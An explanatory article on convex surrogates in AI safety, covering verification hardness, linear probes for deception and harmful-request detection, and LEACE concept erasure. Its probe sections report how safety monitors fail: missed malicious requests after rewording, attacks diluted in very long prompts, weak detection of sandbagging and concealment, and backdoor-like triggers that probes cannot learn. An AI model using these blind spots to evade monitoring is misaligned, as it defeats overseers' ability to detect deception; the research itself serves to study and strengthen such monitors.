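# Convex approximations in AI safety: what they leave out when models are probed, steered, edited and verified

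## Why safety methods replace hard problems with convex ones

In AI safety, a convex approximation is an easier mathematical problem that researchers solve in place of a hard question about a neural network. The hard question may be whether some tiny change to an image can flip a classifier's answer, whether researchers can tell from a language model's internal activations that it is lying, or which weights to change so that a model learns one new fact and keeps the rest. A computer can solve the easier problem, or *convex surrogate*, reliably and with little computation, often by solving a set of linear constraints or evaluating a formula built from averages and covariances. Any resulting proof is about the surrogate, and how much of it applies to the network depends on what the substitution left out and on the direction of the resulting error.

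### Networks and activations

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A and adds a constant vector b (together, an *affine map*), then applies a nonlinear *activation function* f. Bollig (2026) writes this as f(Ax + b) in *Verification of Neural Networks*. The vector a layer produces for a particular input is its *activation*. Researchers read activations when they probe a model and change them when they steer it.

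A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the bend at zero, the stack of layers would reduce to a single affine map, because one affine map followed by another is also affine. The bend lets a network represent functions made of very many flat pieces joined at creases. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain other nonlinear steps, such as attention.

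One of Bollig's example networks has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) is just x₂, the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs are close to the larger input, but three test cases cannot show how far the network strays from the maximum on other inputs. Verification is the attempt to answer such questions for every input at once.

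### Convexity

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with x² or any other bowl shape. Solving a convex problem means finding the lowest value of a convex function over a convex set.

In a convex problem every local minimum is also a global one, so an algorithm that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. In a non-convex problem, a point can be lower than everything around it while a much lower point exists elsewhere. Convexity rules this out. Suppose x is a local minimum and some other permitted point y is lower, so that f(y) < f(x). A straight line from the graph of f at x to the graph at y slopes down all the way, and because f is convex, the graph lies on or below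 that line. In symbols, f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + t·f(y) < f(x) for every t between 0 and 1. A small t gives a point as close to x as one likes, so there are lower points right beside x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local minimum. The set of permitted points has to be convex as well, or some of the points between x and y might not be permitted.

A *linear program* (LP), a widely used type of convex problem, minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. A *semidefinite program* (SDP) does the same for a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, but takes more computation to solve.

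### Why exact answers are hard

Exact verification determines whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. In the most studied case, the set contains all images within a small distance of one correctly classified image. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states the task as a minimisation over this set, where the quantity to minimise is the original class's score minus the score of any other class. If the minimum is positive, the network assigns every image in the set to the original class.

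The input set in this problem is usually a ball or a box, both convex, and the margin is a linear function of the last layer's activation. The nonconvexity comes from the activation functions. The points (z, y) that satisfy y = ReLU(z) form a bent line, which is not a convex set because a straight segment from one arm to the other leaves the line.

One exact method is to try every case. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is affine and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the problem is in NP. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but there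 is no guarantee of how many they can rule out. Salman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a method that is always fast. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in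 NP. Deciding whether some input breaks a network is in NP, because the bad input is itself the short proof. Verification means showing that no bad input exists. Problems like this, in which a "no" has the short proof, form the class coNP. Bollig shows that questions of the form "is there an input such that" are NP-complete for ReLU networks and questions of the form "for all inputs" are coNP-complete.

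Very small networks are enough to produce the difficulty. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. They ask whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between the groups is positive, which is an NP-complete problem. They build a network with one input per node and two hidden neurons for each edge between nodes i and j, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to the distance |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output layer multiplies each distance by its edge's weight and adds the results. When the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. Froese and colleagues prove that if the output is positive for some input, it is also positive for one of these divisions. There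 are three divisions to check for three nodes and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 nodes.

Verification stays hard even when the set of inputs is small. This network has no constant terms, so halving all its inputs halves its output, and a positive output anywhere implies a positive output arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable constants makes the same argument work around any other point. Verification is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set that contains a ball, however small. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the search for a bad input also stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, provided they can be deep.

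"Hard" here means only that an algorithm that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would prove that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time solutions, equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026. Older papers often make the stronger claim that verification needs exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be satisfied, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm takes time of roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

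Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to derive a running-time bound for a related question, whether a ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. That bound is now unsupported, but their coNP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make verification quick. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

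All of these statements concern the worst case. Even if P differs from NP, solvers could work well on the problems people care about, as Computational Complexity also notes, and a particular network may be easy to verify.

### Convex, closed-form and tractable

Exact verification can be written as a convex problem. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it, so in principle one could minimise over the hull of everything the network can do. But a convex problem is easy only when the convex set has a manageable description, and a procedure that quickly produced a short list of linear constraints describing the hull, for every network, would again prove P = NP.

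Convexity isn't required either. Some problems, convex or not, have a *closed-form* solution, meaning that a formula or standard matrix routine returns the answer directly. Fitting a line by least squares is convex and has a closed form. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear classifier, is also convex but has no closed form, so an algorithm has to approach the answer step by step. Finding the direction in which activations vary most is not convex, because it maximises a bowl-shaped function over the surface of a sphere, but an eigenvector routine solves it exactly.

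The literature often calls all three "tractable", which is fair as a description of running time, but they respond differently to added requirements. If the coefficients in a least-squares fit must be non-negative, the formula no longer applies, but the problem is still convex, so a general solver can handle it. Adding the same requirement when finding the direction of greatest variance makes the problem NP-hard.

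### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove a property of a network and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions, under which a verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as no false positives and completeness as no false negatives.

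A program can easily be sound without being complete, by always answering "unknown", or complete without being sound, by always answering "true". Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example of a complete but unsound method, which uses a heuristic to search for a bad input and declares the network safe if it finds none. This method approves every safe network, because there are no bad inputs to find, but it also approves every unsafe network whose bad inputs it misses.

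Some papers use "sound" to mean something closer to "exact". *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) describes exact integer programs as sound and complete and convex relaxations as "complete, but unsound", because a relaxed description of a network includes outputs that the real network can never produce. Those extra outputs do lead to false proofs when the claim under test is that the network *can* reach some output. But a safety *certificate*, a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, usually claims that the network *cannot* reach a bad output. The extra outputs can block a proof of that claim, but they can't create a false one. Under the standard definitions, a verifier built on a convex relaxation is therefore sound and incomplete.

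A verification method that is sound in theory can still have mistakes in its software. When a property is difficult and no tool can find a counterexample, outsiders have no easy way to tell a correct proof from a faulty one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) therefore includes a benchmark called SoundnessBench. Its designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so any tool that reports a property with a planted counterexample as true is wrong.

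### Three kinds of surrogate

The most useful way to classify surrogates is by the direction of their error. A *relaxation* enlarges the set of allowed outcomes until it is convex or otherwise easy to search. Suppose a driver checks whether a lorry with an oddly shaped load will fit through a tunnel by measuring the smallest rectangular box that would contain the lorry and its load. If the box fits, so does the lorry, but the lorry might still fit when the box does not, in which case the driver turns back unnecessarily. The error is always on the cautious side, because the worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as the worst case over the original set inside it.

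Bollig's maximum network gives a numerical example of the same effect. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) also lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. A relaxation that ignores the input shared by the neurons therefore allows any output from 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, since the first neuron reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0. The relaxation correctly proves that the output never exceeds 2, but fails to prove that it never exceeds 1.5, which is also true. The difference between the bound of 2 and the true worst case of 1 is the *relaxation gap*. Tighter enclosures exist, such as the triangle relaxation, which encloses the graph of each ReLU with three linear inequalities. With any enclosure, the relaxed worst case may be a combination of values that the network never produces, so a failed proof does not supply a counterexample. The guarantee also depends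 on the enclosure containing every value the network can produce. If someone estimates each neuron's range from a sample of inputs, the method may still look like a relaxation, but its bounds are no longer guaranteed.

Another kind of surrogate leaves the data unchanged and restricts the class of tools considered. Showing that every tool in the class fails is an exact result about that class, but tools outside it may still succeed. In work on language models, the class is usually linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. *Linear guardedness*, for instance, is the condition that no linear classifier can predict a concept from the data better than a constant guess.

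Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled "yes", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled "no". Provably, no straight line separates the two labels, but the sign of the product of the coordinates gives the label every time. A richer class of classifiers that includes the linear ones can separate everything they can, and sometimes more, so testing only linear classifiers can only underestimate what is readable. A reader who concludes from a linear classifier's failure that nothing can read the label will be falsely reassured.

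*Fitted approximations* have no fixed direction of error, so the same fit can be too high in one region and too low in another. One example is the *Gaussian assumption*, which treats a set of activations as fully described by its mean and covariance. Suppose a measurement's values fall in two equal, tight clusters at −10 and 10. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. A Gaussian with those parameters places 38 per cent of the data between −5 and 5, where there is none. It places only about 10 per cent within one unit of the two cluster centres, although all the data is there.

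Replacing a network by its tangent at one point (*local linearisation*) has the same defect. The tangent to ReLU at z = 1 is the line y = z, which predicts −2 at z = −2, where the true value is 0. This error is downward, but real networks contain weights of both signs, and a negative weight in the next layer would turn it upward. The same problem arises with a truncated *null space*. The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that the matrix sends to zero, but engineers often include directions that it only shrinks a great deal. The matrix's remaining effect in those directions can push the result either way. For any of these fits, we can learn how large the error is only by measuring it on the real network or by deriving a separate bound.

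A single method can introduce more than one kind of error. For example, a formula for steering a model may be proven best only among affine maps and only for exactly Gaussian activations. Affine maps are a restricted class, and the Gaussian is an approximation fitted to the real activations.

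## Detecting a behaviour with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as lying or a malicious request. It gives an activation h the score wᵀh + b, where the weight vector w and the constant b are learned from examples, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Building a probe

The examples need known labels. To study deception, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) prompted Google's Gemma 2 9B model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases they fed in the same factual statement as the model's reply and recorded the activations, so the two classes differed only in the instruction. They discarded the last five tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of each reply so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was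 true.

Each activation belongs to one token and one layer. Researchers usually use the activation at the last token or an average over many tokens. The best layer varies. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from false ones, and the probes worked best at layer 14 in a Llama model, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. They chose layers by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data, scoring on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for scoring.

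The usual measure of a probe's performance is the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best single layers in Lee and colleagues' experiments averaged 0.952, and using the middle layer gave 0.941.

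The standard way to fit the weights is regularised logistic regression. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(wᵀhᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second penalises large weights.

AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed probe needs one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2. The large weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent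 of everything else will raise about 110 false alarms for each attack it catches.

### What the convex fit guarantees

The fit is a convex problem. The margin m = yᵢ(wᵀhᵢ + b) is positive when the probe classifies example i correctly. The loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) has second derivative e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)², which is always positive, so the loss is convex in m. Since m is affine in w and b, the loss is convex in them too, and so is its sum over all the examples. The penalty is strictly convex in w, which leaves exactly one best weight vector, so two people who run the same fit on the same data will get the same probe.

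The penalty is also needed when some plane separates the two classes perfectly. Without it, the loss has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a separating plane always lowers the loss. Activations are often separable because they have so many dimensions. In d dimensions, a plane can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, so 2,000 examples with 4,000 entries each are separable even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy in such a case is therefore no evidence that the probe has detected the behaviour.

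Logistic loss stands in for the number of mistakes, which is NP-hard to minimise over linear classifiers. Every mistake has m ≤ 0 and therefore a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so the average loss divided by log 2 is never less than the share of training examples the probe gets wrong. The training loss gives no such bound for new data. The probe is also optimal only for a particular loss, set of examples and layer, and changing any of these gives a different optimal probe.

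### When the best classifier is linear

In one case a linear probe is the best classifier of any kind. Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ, and that a fraction π of examples are positive. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that h is positive are

log(π/(1 − π)) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. Every remaining term is either constant or linear in h, and the log-odds equal wᵀh + b with

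w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUC under these assumptions, and that logistic regression gives the same direction with enough data.

The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on noisy directions. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, with variance 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The formula gives weights of 1 and 0.01, which yield an AUC of 0.76. If the weights were just the difference between the means, both coordinates would count equally and the AUC would drop to 0.56.

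If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved. Lee and colleagues tested their activations for normality and rejected it for both classes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Σ is also hard to estimate, because for 4,000 dimensions it has about eight million distinct entries. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate had no inverse until they added a multiple of the identity matrix.

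Linear probes fail completely on the four-point example from the previous section, an exclusive-or pattern in which the label is "yes" when the two coordinates have the same sign. Both classes have their mean at the origin. At w = 0 the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference between the means, which here is zero, and in a convex problem a point with zero slope is a global minimum. The solver therefore correctly returns a probe that ignores its input. Other weights are no better. Each class is symmetric about the origin, so reversing the sign of every score leaves both sets of scores unchanged but flips every comparison between them, and the AUC must be exactly 0.5. (Accuracy can mislead here: the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 gets three of the four points right.)

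Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, many high-level concepts correspond to single directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations can detect them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the prevailing view but cites growing evidence that some features don't have this simple structure. Even where the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a good direction exists. Fitting a probe to one dataset may produce a different direction that works equally well on that dataset and nowhere else.

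### Probes on unfamiliar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how badly this can fail. They trained classifiers, mainly support vector machines, which are closely related to logistic regression, on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out examples from the same sources.

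Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, but in their detailed results it fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of benign instructions. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only malicious requests, it fell by 56 to 99 points, and one probe caught none of the HarmBench requests. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from the more dangerous kind of error, classifying malicious requests as benign. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so we cannot tell whether the probes had lost the ability to rank malicious requests above benign ones or whether all the scores had shifted below the threshold.

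Several controls suggest that the probes had learned surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier given only the words and short phrases in each prompt scored 84 to 100 per cent on the original datasets, so the task did not require understanding harm. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious, and accuracy fell to between 8 and 37 per cent. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The recovery is weaker evidence than the drop, because a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as benign would also produce it. The probes also raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

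The models contained the information needed to recognise malicious requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify the requests, the models identified at least 96 per cent of the malicious ones.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with varying prompt pairs, layers, training facts and token choices, then measured how much of the variation in AUC each factor explained. The honest/deceptive prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent, the layer 2.7 per cent and the training facts 2.5 per cent. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 per cent. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and the team tried dozens of prompt pairs but only three layers, though the wording of one instruction clearly has a large effect on AUC.

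They then tested probes on ten deception datasets. The standard prompt pair had a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the mean to 0.797. This last figure is an upper bound, because they chose each probe by its score on the dataset used to test it. In a fairer test, on synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

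On one dataset, where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Linear probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a direction that separated honest answers from deceptive ones nearly always existed, but training on generic honesty prompts did not find it.

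In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether probes generalise better when restricted to a few directions in the activations. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. A probe on the full activation had an AUC of 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They then took the 100 leading *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and added them to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset. With about 15 components, probes whose weights were trained only on the role-playing data reached AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832 on the same two tests.

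Fitting the probe to a fixed set of components is a convex problem, but choosing the set is not. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and a greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best one. The search also needed labels from the new data, which a developer facing an unforeseen kind of deception would not have. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from its most extreme examples and judge whether it would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest raised the AUC to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Ranking components by the original probe's weights did not help, so the weights did not show which parts of the probe would transfer. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

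### Would a more flexible probe do better?

A linear probe needs little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations and the probe only adds one weighted sum. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, small probes, including nonlinear ones, matched language-model classifiers and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When there are few labelled examples, a linear probe is also less able to overfit than a network with thousands of extra parameters, and on many tasks the network's extra flexibility adds little.

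Lee and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and the AUC changed by no more than 0.002 in any of the nine settings. They also removed the direction joining the two class means, and linear detection fell to chance. This second result is weaker evidence that the signal was linear, because a linear fit has nothing to detect once the class means are equal, as in the exclusive-or example. But the MLP comparison covers only prepared pairs of true and false answers. In a small trial on text that a model had generated itself, the same mean-difference direction scored 0.477.

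Most other comparisons also find that nonlinear probes do little or no better than linear ones. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Across four models, bilinear, polynomial and MLP probes scored between 0.7 points lower and 1.5 points higher than linear probes on F1, which combines precision and recall. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that an MLP raised AUC by 0.037 on average, mostly within the margin of error. On the hardest shift, difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the standard MLP did worse than the standard linear probe.

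The clearest case for nonlinear probes involves a label that resembles exclusive-or. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was right. Neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label on its own, so cues such as answer length don't help. Linear probes still beat chance, presumably because the network had already partly combined information about the answer and the word. MLP probes beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 AUC on the training dataset and in five of six transfers to other datasets.

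The same experiments allow a rough comparison between increasing the probe's capacity and changing its training data. Averaged over the six transfers, replacing the best type of linear probe with an MLP raised AUC by about 0.04. Switching the MLP's training labels from ordinary correct/incorrect labels to the balanced ones raised it by about 0.05, but also changed which token the probe read.

On long inputs, a probe's accuracy can depend mainly on how it combines tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues hid in very long prompts, because 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 contribute only about 0.01 per cent of the mean. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88 per cent. Training it on long prompts cut that to 1.3 per cent but took 22 times the resources. A version that used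 the highest score from any ten-token window missed 3 per cent after training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues concluded that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used 163,016 transcripts labelled for falsehoods, similarly found that larger training sets and higher-capacity probes each improved the detection of sabotage by AI agents.

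Extra capacity helps a probe when the label depends on an interaction or when the evidence occupies a small part of a long input, but it does not correct for training data in which the wrong cue predicts the label. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an MLP failed on the reworded harmless prompts just as the linear classifiers did. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) also describes a theoretical limit. It considers a model whose bad behaviour depends on a trigger resembling a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic rule whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm. An MLP could represent such a rule, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient training method could learn it from a feasible number of examples.

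### Checks that expose a bad probe

A quick test is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The AUC on held-out data should fall to 0.5, as it did for Lee and colleagues, and anything higher means that information is leaking from the test data. Another test is to train a classifier on the text alone, using word counts or just length. If it does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing. Length alone gave Lee and colleagues an AUC of at most 0.61, far below their probe's.

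Editing the inputs is more revealing. A developer can change an input's meaning while keeping its form, as Wang and colleagues did, and then do the reverse. A probe for harmful content should respond only to the change in meaning.

The developer should test a probe on whole datasets that were not used to train it or to choose the layer, prompts or threshold, because a random split of one dataset has the same quirks in both parts. Each new dataset should contain both classes, so that the developer can compute an AUC as well as error rates at the deployed threshold. If the AUC is poor, the developer can train a second linear probe on the new data to check whether the concept is linearly readable there. If that probe also fails, the developer should try a nonlinear one before concluding that the information is absent.

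If a probe has a good AUC but bad error rates, the problem is probably its threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes what happens when developers update a model but keep its old probe. An MLP probe's AUC changed by less than 0.01 in all nine test cases, but with the old threshold its false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of two or more in seven of them. A linear probe's false-alarm rate was off by that much in eight of the nine. Resetting the threshold on fresh data brought the rate within a factor of two of its target every time.

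## Erasing a concept with a linear projection

*Concept erasure* changes a model's activations as little as possible while ensuring that no probe or other classifier can read a given concept from them. For example, a company could erase gender from the representations of CVs before a screening system uses them. Researchers also erase concepts to find out what a model relies on. If the model's behaviour changes once a concept is gone, it was probably using that concept.

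*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the full problem in terms of mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another. The edited activation should carry no bits about the concept and as many as possible about the original activation. Both quantities are hard to estimate from a finite sample. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solve an easier problem. They hide the concept only from linear classifiers, and they measure the damage by the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations. This problem is convex, and its solution, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), has a closed form.

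### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor maps an activation h to the scores Ah + b, one for each class of the concept, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the true class badly. Activations *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, such as the logistic loss.

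Belrose and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation, so there is no need to check every predictor and every loss. One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. Within class i, the average loss is therefore at least the loss of the average scores, Aμᵢ + b, where μᵢ is the class mean. If every class has the same mean μ, the average scores are Aμ + b in every class, which is a constant guess, so the predictor cannot do better than the best constant guess.

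Conversely, if two classes have different mean activations, the slope of the logistic loss at the best constant guess is not zero. Some linear predictor therefore has a lower loss, so the activations do not guard the concept.

Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance. Let cⱼ be 1 for examples in class j and 0 for all others, and let pⱼ be the share of examples in class j. Then for each entry hᵢ of the activation,

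Cov(hᵢ, cⱼ) = pⱼ(E[hᵢ | class j] − E[hᵢ])

The left side is zero for every i and j exactly when every class mean equals the overall mean.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

LEACE is an affine map, r(h) = Ph + d. If C is the matrix of covariances between the entries of h and the class indicators cⱼ, the covariances after the edit are PC. The edit therefore guards the concept exactly when PC = 0, which means that the columns of C lie in the null space of P. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including P = 0, which erases all information in h. LEACE uses the P and d that minimise E‖r(h) − h‖² subject to PC = 0, a convex quadratic problem with a linear constraint.

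The solution is easiest to find after *whitening*, a change of coordinates that makes the components of the activations uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. Let μ be the overall mean of the activations, Σ their covariance and W = Σ^(−1/2), or the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2) if Σ has no inverse. Whitening an activation h gives u = W(h − μ). We can rotate the coordinates of u so that only the first k correlate with the concept, where k is at most one less than the number of classes.

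Each entry of h is a constant plus a weighted sum Σⱼmⱼuⱼ of the whitened coordinates, and the edited entry is a constant plus some other weighted sum Σⱼaⱼuⱼ. Leaving the mean unchanged is best, and since the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared change is then Σⱼ(aⱼ − mⱼ)². To remove all covariance with the concept, the first k weights aⱼ must be zero. The others are free, and the change is smallest if they stay as they were. The best edit therefore deletes the k whitened coordinates that correlate with the concept, keeps the rest and undoes the whitening:

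r(h) = h − W⁻¹ΠW(h − μ)

Here Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WC. The same map is optimal even when changes in some directions are weighted more heavily than changes in others, because the argument applies to each entry separately in any coordinate system.

With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between the class means,

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

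LEACE measures each activation along Σ⁻¹δ and then subtracts a multiple of δ. Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the best linear probe when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂. x₁ and the label are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. x₂ is their sum, so only x₂ correlates with the label. Setting x₂ to zero erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, which is independent of the label but predicts part of x₂, so the mean squared change is only 1. LEACE is an oblique projection, while most earlier methods used orthogonal ones.

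To apply LEACE, a developer computes means and covariances in one pass over labelled activations, and can then edit other activations without labels. Belrose and colleagues tested it on final-layer activations from BERT, an early language model, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Erasing part of speech, which had 18 classes, removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the directions it uses, removed 360 and still left part of speech linearly readable.

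### What "perfect" covers

In the title *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form*, "perfect" refers to linear guardedness. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is −1 or 1 in one class and −3 or 3 in the other, with equal probabilities. Both classes have mean zero, so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But testing whether the absolute value exceeds 2 identifies the class every time.

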